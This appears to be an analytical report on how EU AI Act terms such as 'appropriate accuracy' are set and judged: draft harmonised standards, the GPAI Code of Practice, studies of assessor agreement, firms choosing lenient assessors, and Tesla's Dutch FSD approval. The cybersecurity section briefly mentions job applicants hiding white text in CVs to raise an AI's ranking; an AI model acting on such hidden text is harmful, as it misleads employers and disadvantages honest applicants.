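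A management standard can't determine what share of diseased scans a model should find. Suppose two firms follow the same procedure: a doctor approves a sensitivity target in writing, engineers test the model, and the firm releases it only if it meets the target. If the doctor approves 90% at one firm and 75% at the other, a model with 80% sensitivity would fail at the first and pass at the second, but an auditor would find both management systems in order. EN 18286 could hardly set its own figure, because it also applies to CV sorting and credit scoring.

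Good procedures can still expose some weak safety arguments. If a procedure requires someone to compare the test sample with the people the customer will use the system on, that person has a good chance of noticing that a CV sorter meant for nurses was tested only on sales applicants. But this works only if that person takes the comparison seriously and has the authority to stop the sale.

The drafters also chose not to tie providers to particular technical methods. A standard can make a "normative reference" to another standard, which then becomes part of what a firm must follow to conform. Smith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the draft of EN 18286 deliberately avoided such references and used annexes with mapping tables for information only. A hospital supplier and a bank can therefore choose different test methods, and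 an assessor can't use EN 18286 to insist on any particular one.

### What is known about the drafts

The Commission wanted the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. The table summarises the most relevant drafts. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Draft | Status in 2026 | Published description |
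|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In enquiry from May; publication forecast for March 2027 | A process for finding, estimating, controlling and monitoring risks |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In enquiry from May | Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias |
| Data | prEN 18284 | In development in July | Quality and governance of datasets |
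| Accuracy and robustness | Earlier prEN 18229-2 | Unclear | How to select, measure and validate metrics, and what to document |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July | Evaluation methods |

More information is available about risk management than about the other subjects. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that the drafters finished their text in December and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope, before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments on a draft. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. That would be about eight months before the requirements start to apply to CV sorters, and the Commission would still have to review the standard before citing it.

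Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), says the draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It treats acceptable risk in a similar way to the medical device standard ISO 14971. Each provider must set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but the draft itself doesn't say how much risk is too much, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN.

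Objective criteria should make assessors more consistent. If the provider of the scan model writes that accuracy may fall by no more than one percentage point under noise, every assessor can verify that an accuracy of 95.25% meets the criterion. But they may then all pass a model that misses 35% of diseased patients in noisy scans. Their verdicts would be reliable, but their validity would depend on whether anybody questioned the criterion. The full draft may prevent this with rules for choosing criteria, such as a requirement that the provider consider missed cases separately.

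The bias draft will also have to address competing measures of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 20 of the men and 30 of the women are suitable. A program that shortlists 80% of the suitable people from each group, and nobody else, shortlists 16 men and 24 women. Someone who defines fairness as shortlisting equal numbers of men and women would object. But if the program shortlists 20 from each group, it can include all the suitable men, while at least 10 suitable women miss out. If the standard requires providers to measure bias without specifying which measure takes priority, a provider can choose the one that suits its product.

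The main question for cybersecurity is which attackers to defend against. A job applicant might hide white text in a CV to get a better ranking, while a competitor might try to steal the model. A provider could justify testing only against the applicant, since the Act requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. iTeh Standards lists the draft cybersecurity standard as in enquiry from 7 May 2026, the same date as the draft on risk management.

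The standards work on accuracy and robustness has the least certain status. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute, listed the two topics as Part 2 of the draft series prEN 18229, with comments due by 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 2 as covering transparency and named no general draft on accuracy or robustness. But it named only 17 of the 35 documents in development, so the work may continue under another number.

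Comments on a draft may not improve the first edition much. Under their exceptional measures to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote if the enquiry has a positive result. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version of the standard. A hospital that points out an ambiguous clause during the enquiry could still find it in the published standard, which providers would apply until the revision.

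### Can sector standards and benchmarks fill the gap?

Tamponi and colleagues think standards can fill much of the gap the AI Act leaves. General standards would define shared terms and principles, while standards for particular fields would identify the relevant risks and suitable tests. Benchmarks would support this, as would sandboxes, where firms try out systems under an authority's supervision. Each provider would then not have to work everything out alone.

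In the scan example, a sector standard for one type of screening could name sensitivity as the main metric, specify the noise and the mix of patients, and limit the fall in sensitivity to five points. Any competent assessor would then fail the model. Such a rule is feasible because products for the same screening programme face similar patients and make similar errors.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are more sceptical. They expect the harmonised standards to support procedural compliance but leave the main value choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the law. This is partly because European standards bodies tend to avoid hard normative questions and researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates across fields. They also doubt that the more specific documents now in preparation will resolve these choices. Those documents cover tasks such as language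 processing and computer vision, which includes both tumour detection and face recognition.

Experience with medical devices gives some support to the sceptics. The Medical Device Regulation applies to a single sector, but nobody has developed the common specifications that were supposed to explain "sufficient clinical evidence". So even a single sector needs somebody with the authority and will to choose a number. This is evidence about what committees are likely to do, but it doesn't show that a sector threshold would fail if they adopted one.

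Benchmarks could settle a different part of the problem. Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether anyone was developing them for this purpose. A shared collection of noisy scans would at least stop providers from choosing conveniently mild noise and let buyers compare products directly. Somebody would still have to set a pass mark. A provider could also tune its model to a public benchmark and get a score that overstates how well the model works in a hospital.

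### Who can see how the wording came about

Knowing why the drafters left a clause open helps readers interpret it. A provider may argue that a standard doesn't mention sensitivity because the committee thought it unnecessary, when the committee had expected a medical standard to cover it. Records of the committee's discussion could settle the point, but the public can't read them.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained about the development of EU AI standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. IOI's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint. The group argued that the standardisation bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish the minutes of their meetings, and that the Commission had failed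 to ensure a balanced representation of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission how it would review the substance of AI standards. Her questions covered which criteria it would apply, whether it had the expertise in-house, and whether it would consider replacing deficient standards with common specifications.

The criteria matter because the Commission's review is the last check before a standard gains legal effect. Smith remarks that the standards bodies could in theory adopt a standard that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". A less extreme problem is a standard that largely repeats the Act's wording, which would match the law but would not help a provider work out what to do. The Commission could approve that standard if it checks only for consistency with the Act, but should send it back if it also checks whether two assessors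 could apply the text in the same way.

European Ombudsman Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request was published on 27 November, six weeks after EN 18286 took effect. Publishing minutes and experts' names would help outsiders see whose preferences shaped a clause and which alternatives the committee rejected. It would not make the clause more precise, and members might become less willing to compromise if their employers and customers could read what they said.

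Reading the standards also costs money. The German and English edition of the draft on risk management, which DIN opened for comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, costs at least €173.40. That is a small sum for a software company, but an unsuccessful job applicant who wanted to know which standard the employer's program had to meet might well not pay it.

### The code for general-purpose models

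General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter in the Act. By October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for them. Instead, the Commission points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to standards, but following the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

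The Code has open terms of its own. Commitment 8 concerns who at a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It has three measures:

- Measure 8.1 requires the provider to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.
- Measure 8.2 requires "appropriate resources" for the people with these responsibilities, including staff, money, information and computing power.
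- Measure 8.3 requires the provider to promote a "healthy risk culture".

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines how to interpret the Code's commitment on allocating responsibility for risk. It uses the usual methods of EU law, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also compares the commitment's measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, recommends priorities for each measure, and gives a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

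These methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a small provider makes one manager responsible for both owning a risk and assurance, which means checking that the firm manages the risk properly. A literal reader could accept this because the provider has allocated every responsibility on the list. A reader who starts from the purpose would probably object that the manager is checking their own work. An official checklist can settle cases like this without changing the Code, if firms and the authorities use it.

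The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it considers that measure most in need of clarification, and examines the other two in less depth. Yet "appropriate resources" is the same kind of open term as "appropriate level of accuracy". One provider could defend a risk team of five people and another a team of fifty, even if their models posed similar risks.

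## Would assessors of AI systems agree with one another?

There is little direct evidence yet, because assessors have no record of judging products under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In the closest experiment, legal experts scored written descriptions of AI systems. They agreed moderately well overall, but their scores for one file ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. The other evidence comes from a security review, from people who judged their own systems, and from audits and tests outside the Act.

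### Who the outside assessors will be

Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the providers it assesses and to have sufficient staff who know the relevant types of AI, data processing and the Act's requirements. "Sufficient" is also an open term, so one member state could designate a body with two machine learning specialists while another required ten.

Existing notified bodies may assess the AI in products such as medical devices without a designation under the Act until January 2028. The AI requirements for those products become compulsory about six months later, so these bodies will presumably need a designation by then. The European Union's July 2026 amendment also made the Commission itself responsible for assessing systems that its AI Office supervises and that need an outside assessment, including certain systems built on the provider's own general-purpose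 model.

Outside assessors will not all have the same background. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, explain that accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. A national authority checks the body against an international standard. For the Act's own procedure, Europe's accreditation bodies recommend the standard for organisations that certify products. For some machinery, boats and radio equipment, they recommend the standard for auditors of management systems, with added product knowledge.

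Assessors will also follow different procedures. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, compared the procedures in the product laws that the Act relies on. Many of these laws let a manufacturer choose a procedure with no compulsory audit of its quality management system, although such an audit is central to the Act's own procedure. A notified body could therefore approve an AI safety component without auditing how the firm monitors it after sale. The July amendment brought these assessments closer to covering all of the provider's duties, so this gap may have narrowed.

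Critics also object that bodies chosen for their expertise in product safety must now judge whether AI systems respect fundamental rights. An engineer who can test whether a surgical robot stops in time may have no training in deciding whether a gap in accuracy between ethnic groups amounts to discrimination. Notified bodies don't assess hiring or credit-scoring systems, so the providers of those systems answer the same questions themselves, and they may know no more about discrimination than the engineer does.

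### When a biometric system needs an outside assessor

Biometric systems are the only standalone high-risk systems that may need a notified body. They include remote identification, emotion recognition and software that sorts people by sensitive characteristics. Under Article 43, the provider can avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards or common specifications in full. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

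The standards have to cover the requirements for the system itself, such as risk management, data and accuracy. EN 18286 alone is not enough because it covers quality management, which is a separate duty. The easier route will become available only when the Commission cites standards for those requirements or adopts common specifications.

The rule makes sense if a standard settles most of the questions an outside assessor would ask, but less so if the standard contains open terms. Suppose a standard on accuracy calls for tests on an "adequate" sample. The provider of an emotion recognition system considers its sample adequate, concludes that it has applied the standard in full and chooses internal control. A notified body might have found the sample too small, in which case the provider applied the standard only in part and needed a notified body. But no notified body sees the file, so a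 mistake may not come to light until an authority investigates the product on the market.

### Six legal experts and 120 files

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act by comparing their verdicts with those of humans. Hardly any real technical documentation is public, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. The systems cover eight high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and each excerpt addresses a single article of the Act. The researchers intended a third of the excerpts to show compliance and the rest to show a breach.

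One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards in a city. The outlying districts have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underestimated the risk there. The firm discloses this, describes a partial correction and warns users. One reader could fail the data as unrepresentative, while another could accept it because the firm had found the problem and limited the system's use.

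Six people scored the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them rated each excerpt's probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Much of the disagreement came from two of the six experts. One had an average bias of about −0.9 points and the other of +0.6, a gap of 1.5 points on a five-point scale. If the lenient expert rated a file 4, for a high probability of compliance, the strict one would typically have rated it 2 or 3. Without these two, alpha rises to about 0.79, though removing the most extreme raters would improve agreement on almost any panel. Biases this large suggest that the experts differed in strictness and didn't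 just make random errors.

The experts disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness. They split most widely on an excerpt about risk management in a credit scoring system, which one expert rated 1 and the other two rated 5.

Notified bodies might agree more than this panel did. Their staff should have more experience, and they can ask the provider for missing information. The experts spent about 20 minutes on each excerpt, whereas estimates for a full assessment run to two and a half days. On the other hand, a breach deliberately written into a file may be easier to spot than the borderline cases in real documentation. Because the researchers excluded biometric systems, all eight uses are ones that providers assess by internal control. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how differently providers' own lawyers might read the Act than of how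 differently notified bodies would.

The best of the ten language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A median smooths out strict and lenient scores, so this doesn't mean that the model judged better than the individual experts. Another model, o3 mini, scored higher than the median on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%. If many firms checked their files with the same lenient model, the verdicts would be consistent but too favourable.

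### Two assessors with the same scoring guide

A more detailed scoring guide should leave less room for disagreement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) contains one for security controls, such as limits on how many requests a user can send. The guide defines four levels for each control, from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), and lists the files that count as evidence. Two assessors independently scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM. Their 30 pairs of scores were as follows.

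| | B scores 0 | B scores 1 | B scores 2 | B scores 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assessor A scores 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Assessor A scores 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Assessor A scores 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Assessor A scores 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were one level apart in 11 of the other 12. Kappa was 0.41 unweighted and as high as 0.73 when weighted. Huang and colleagues think that disagreements of this size are unlikely to dominate the final results.

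The table gives some reason to doubt that assessors would agree. In seven of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored the control as missing and the other found at least some of it. This difference can matter a great deal, because the researchers' framework puts an attack in the most feasible class if any core defence against it is absent. The assessors also agreed much less on KServe (7 of 15 scores) than on vLLM (11 of 15), so the same guide can work well on one product and poorly on another.

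Many disagreements arose because a project described a security practice without including a file that proved it. For example, a project might say it scans its code for vulnerabilities but have no automated check that blocks unsafe code. One assessor may give credit for the description while the other wants to see the check. On vulnerability scanning in KServe, one assessor gave a score of 0 and the other gave a 2. If the evidence was still ambiguous after they discussed it, they kept the lower score.

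Notified bodies will face the same question when a provider's file describes a procedure but contains little proof that anyone follows it. The exercise is too small to predict how often notified bodies would disagree. With 30 scores, the 95% confidence interval for exact agreement runs from roughly 42% to 75%, and the same two people judged both projects. The exercise covered only security, and neither assessor had to decide whether a product could go on sale.

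### Developers who passed their own system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed an emotion recognition system that they had rebuilt themselves. The system belongs to an art installation in which a camera captures a visitor's face and the film changes with the visitor's mood. They used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, but covered only two of its six dimensions, reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

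The exercise improved the system. The first version chose correctly among four emotions in about 54% of cases, but its average confidence was 27%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess. The developers had not noticed the low confidence from the accuracy figures alone. They changed the model and its training data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 79%.

They then passed the new version on both dimensions, although it was right for only 46% of faces in the over-70 group, compared with more than 68% for younger people. They explain that they could not find more training data for older faces and that older people are not the installation's main audience, but say the gap would need fixing before other uses. Their reading of fairness is defensible for an art installation, but another assessor could have asked for a warning to older visitors or refused to pass the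 system.

The reliability result can be challenged in a similar way. The developers count the rise in confidence as an improvement. But a model that is 79% confident and 68% accurate is overconfident if both figures describe the same predictions, and another assessor might treat that overconfidence as a defect.

A firm selling such a system would fall under the Act's biometric rule. The study had no second assessor, so it can't show whether a notified body would have decided differently. It does show that developers can find and fix one serious fault in their own system and still excuse another.

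### Deciding whether the Act applies

A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk doesn't need a conformity assessment. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people decide which risk class a system belongs to. They built an online questionnaire that leads the user to a risk class, and 78 employees of one large company used it to classify AI systems, 11 under observation and 67 alone.

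Twenty-one of the 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question of whether another EU law covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of about 20 laws. Participants in the observed sessions also struggled with the term "safety component", which the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define differently. Afterwards, only half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident about using the tool without help.

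The 2026 amendment narrows the definition of a safety component. The component's intended purpose, which the provider determines, must now be to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. One system in the study shows the voltage in local electricity grids in real time. It is probably a safety component if its provider says it prevents dangerous overloads, but probably not if the provider says it helps engineers plan maintenance, even if the software is identical. The new definition may make systems easier to classify, but it also lets providers influence the classification.

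Schnitzer and colleagues' figures show how often people found the questions hard. They can't show how often people disagreed or were wrong, because the researchers did not have two people classify the same system and did not check the classifications against a correct answer.

Some developers publish their own reading of the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched the description pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Of about 4.2 million pages, only 1,394 had a relevant mention of the Act. On 1,129 of these, the owner claimed to comply or said who was responsible for compliance, often in a sentence or two that didn't explain how the product complied.

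On nine pages, the owners argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner wrote that a model was not a general-purpose model because its training had used too little computing power. But the threshold the owner cited comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, and the Act's definition has no such threshold. Another owner wrote that no authority yet existed to certify conformity.

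These nine pages are public statements by owners, and many concern general-purpose models, which notified bodies don't assess. Most products on the platform may also have no reason to mention the Act. The pages therefore can't be used to estimate how common misreadings are, but they show that developers are already deciding what the law means without an outside check.

### New York's bias audits

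Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some kinds of hiring software to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates what share of each sex and ethnic group the software selects, then divides each share by that of the most-selected group. If a CV sorter selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, but the law sets no minimum acceptable ratio.

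Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratios, but the law is less clear about which software it covers and who may audit it. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits. It found that auditors, software vendors and employers had worked out these definitions themselves, in ways that failed to protect applicants. People also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that auditors had taken on.

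The New York State Comptroller's review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), allows a rough comparison between two sets of reviewers. The city department that enforces the law checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

These were only potential breaches, and the comptroller's auditors had a reason to search harder because they were looking for weaknesses in the department's work. Both sets of reviewers were also checking whether employers had followed the law, which is a different task from judging whether an AI system is safe. Even so, the gap is large for a law whose central test is simple arithmetic. Notified bodies could differ in the same way if some search a provider's file for problems and others mainly check that it is complete.

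### Different results from the same model

Assessors can also disagree because their tests produce different numbers. In November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore reported on a joint test of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method changed the results. In a later exercise, institutes from more countries tested two models in ten languages and had both people and a language model judge the answers. The language model's reliability as a judge varied.

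A minor choice, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task, can change an assessor's verdict. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries. If one laboratory allows a single attempt and another allows five independent ones, the first will record success on about 20% of such tasks and the second on about 67%. Both figures are correct, but the laboratories would reach opposite verdicts if the threshold were 50%.

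The eight medical reviewers mostly disagreed about what the law required, but the institutes got different results without interpreting a law. Notified bodies could have the same problem, because Annex VII requires them to run adequate tests of their own if the provider's tests don't satisfy them. Two bodies that agreed on the meaning of "an appropriate level of accuracy" might still measure different levels in the same product.

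The institutes ran these exercises to improve their methods and did not have to pass or fail a product, so their results can't show how often differences in testing would change a notified body's verdict. That depends on how close the product is to the threshold. A difference of three percentage points could change the verdict on a product that clears the threshold by one point, but not on one that clears it by ten.

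## Can a firm choose the assessor whose reading suits it?

A firm can, within limits, choose the assessor whose reading suits it. A firm that needs a notified body can generally choose which one to apply to, and a carmaker can take a new model to any national authority in the EU. In both cases the firm pays for the assessment. EU law stops a firm from sending the same file to several notified bodies at once, but it doesn't stop the firm from picking one it expects to be lenient. Studies of pollution auditors in India and car testers in New York found that inspectors who depended on their customers passed plants and cars that should have failed. There seems to be no comparable study of notified bodies.

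### Why choice makes disagreement matter more

Suppose each of five assessors has an independent 20% chance of accepting a certain weak file. If an authority sends the file to one of them at random, it has a 20% chance of passing. If the firm can try all five in turn, it fails only if all five refuse, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The firm therefore has about a 67% chance of getting its certificate. With ten assessors, the chance would be about 89%.

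Searching for another assessor also helps firms with good products that one assessor has wrongly refused. Suppose each assessor accepts a strong file with probability 0.9, and firms submit 100 strong files and 100 weak ones.

| | Strong files accepted | Weak files accepted | Weak files as a share of all certificates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One assessor, chosen at random | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Up to five assessors, tried in turn | 100 | 67 | 40% |

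Ten more strong products reach the market, along with 47 more weak ones. Buyers have much less reason to trust a certificate than before, although no assessor has become more lenient.

These figures hold only if the assessors decide independently. If all five interpret a clause the same way, a firm that fails with one will fail with the others and gains nothing by searching. At the other extreme, one of the five might accept every weak file while the other four accept none. The average acceptance rate would still be 20%, but a firm that knew which assessor was lenient would need only one application. It could learn this from the assessments of its earlier products, from other manufacturers or from a consultant who has worked with several assessors.

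Firms' freedom to choose also puts pressure on assessors. A notified body that refuses many applications may lose customers to one that refuses few, even if no firm asks for a favour. Where the legal standard is "sufficient", a body can adopt a more lenient but still defensible interpretation without breaking any rule.

### What the law forbids

Article 53 of the Medical Device Regulation prohibits a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies at the same time for the same assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before a decision, the notified body must tell the other bodies. A manufacturer that then applies elsewhere must declare the withdrawal and provide information about any earlier refusal.

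The AI Act has similar rules. Under Annex VII, an application must include a written declaration that "the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body". Article 45 requires notified bodies to inform one another of certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn.

The declaration in Annex VII is open to interpretation. Read literally, it would prevent a provider from ever taking a refused application to a second body. Its purpose might suggest that it only rules out simultaneous applications. A provider that adds 50 test cases after a refusal could also argue that its application is no longer the same.

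Both laws allow a firm to apply to another notified body after a refusal. The next body will know about the refusal but can reach its own conclusion, which is reasonable because the first may have been wrong. Time probably limits repeated applications more than the law does. An assessment of a medical device often takes a year or more, so going through five notified bodies in turn would take too long for most firms.

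The rules restrict the choice of the first assessor much less. A firm can ask several notified bodies about their prices, waiting times and experience before it applies, and it doesn't have to declare these enquiries afterwards. If it already knows which body is lenient, a ban on parallel applications doesn't stop it from choosing that one. A provider under internal control assesses itself, so it doesn't need to search.

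### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when firms can no longer choose and pay their auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

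The scheme already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

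The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories. For two years, about half of them came under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

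The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of these plants. For particulate air pollution, 59% of the colleges' readings were above the legal limit, compared with only 7% of the auditors' readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

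Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that had not chosen them. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut back, though the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

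The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from taking away the plants' choice of auditor, because the researchers introduced most of the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements.

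Gujarat's pollution limits were numbers, so the auditors had no vague wording to exploit and reported false readings instead. A precise threshold evidently doesn't protect against an assessor who wants to please the client. An open term makes leniency easier, because the assessor doesn't have to falsify anything, and also harder to detect. An engineer can measure the dust from a chimney again, but a second notified body can disagree that the evidence is "sufficient" without proving that the first was biased.

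### Car testers in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined whether competition makes testers more lenient, using 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't offer discounts, but they could attract drivers by passing their cars. Most stations also sold repairs, which made loyal customers valuable. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

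About 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the area and each car's model, age and mileage. Since about 7% of cars failed, each additional rival turned slightly more than one in every 100 failures into a pass.

The effect is small, but its details are hard to explain without leniency, although a higher pass rate alone could have an innocent cause, such as better-maintained cars in busy areas. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and they didn't pass more cars when rivals were nearby. The effect appeared mainly in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, which mechanics could more easily help through the test by clearing stored fault codes. Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Competition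 made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

Stricter limits may not solve the problem either. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

Notified bodies may face less competitive pressure than these garages. There are far fewer of them, and a body with a long waiting list can easily replace a customer who leaves. But one large manufacturer may be worth much more to a notified body than one motorist is to a garage. Laboratories that compete to evaluate the security of IT products are probably a closer comparison.

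### Carmakers and national authorities

For type approval, the assessors are public authorities, but the manufacturer can choose among them. It may apply in any member state, regardless of where it builds or sells the car, but it can submit only one application for each model. The approval holds throughout the EU. Private testing firms, called technical services, do much of the testing, usually at the manufacturer's expense.

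The diesel scandal exposed weaknesses in this system. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. European authorities had approved the cars sold in Europe, but it was American regulators who uncovered the software. Other carmakers reduced their emission controls in cold weather, relying on a legal exception for protecting the engine. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the EU's ban on such devices, and criticised the lack of EU oversight of national authorities.

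Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, left manufacturers free to choose an authority but added checks on the result:

- Member states must test vehicles already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle.
- The Commission periodically assesses the national authorities that grant approvals.

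A country with two million new registrations a year must therefore carry out at least 50 tests. The European Court of Auditors reviewed the reform in 2019 and pointed out that its success would depend largely on how member states carried out these checks.

Such tests work well for exhaust gases, because a second laboratory can show that the first result was wrong. They help less when the approval depends on a judgement that a new kind of system is safe enough.

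### Tesla's application in the Netherlands

Article 39 of the same Regulation covers new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. The manufacturer must show that the technology ensures "at least an equivalent level of safety", which is another open term. One authority can then grant a provisional approval valid only in its own country. Other countries may accept that approval, and the member states vote on whether to allow the technology throughout the EU.

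Tesla used this route when it applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for approval of a driver assistance system then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system takes over many driving tasks. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be ready to steer, and they remain responsible. RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after examining the system for more than a year and a half. A senior RDW manager said drivers could use it in all road conditions, including narrow streets with cyclists (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*).

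In its April statement, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver strictly. By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said only that it was "at least as safe as" the others. This claim is weaker, since it would be true of a system that brought no improvement, but it is closer to what Article 39 requires.

The June document also describes the evidence. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs and spent over 3,000 hours on testing. It used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe and compared test vehicles that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. After the approval, it required monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones. By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

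RDW clearly did more than read Tesla's file, but these distances are short for measuring rare events. Suppose similar cars have one serious crash every 10 million kilometres. If the system made no difference, 1.8 million kilometres would produce about 0.2 serious crashes on average. A useful comparison would have to use something more frequent, such as sudden braking, and someone would have to decide how well that predicts crashes. The 24 million kilometres would produce 2.4 on average, with a 9% chance of none. The record also depends on which incidents RDW considers relevant.

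Outsiders can't easily check these judgements. Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish, and that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation that found the safety evidence thinner than Tesla claims.

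### How other countries responded

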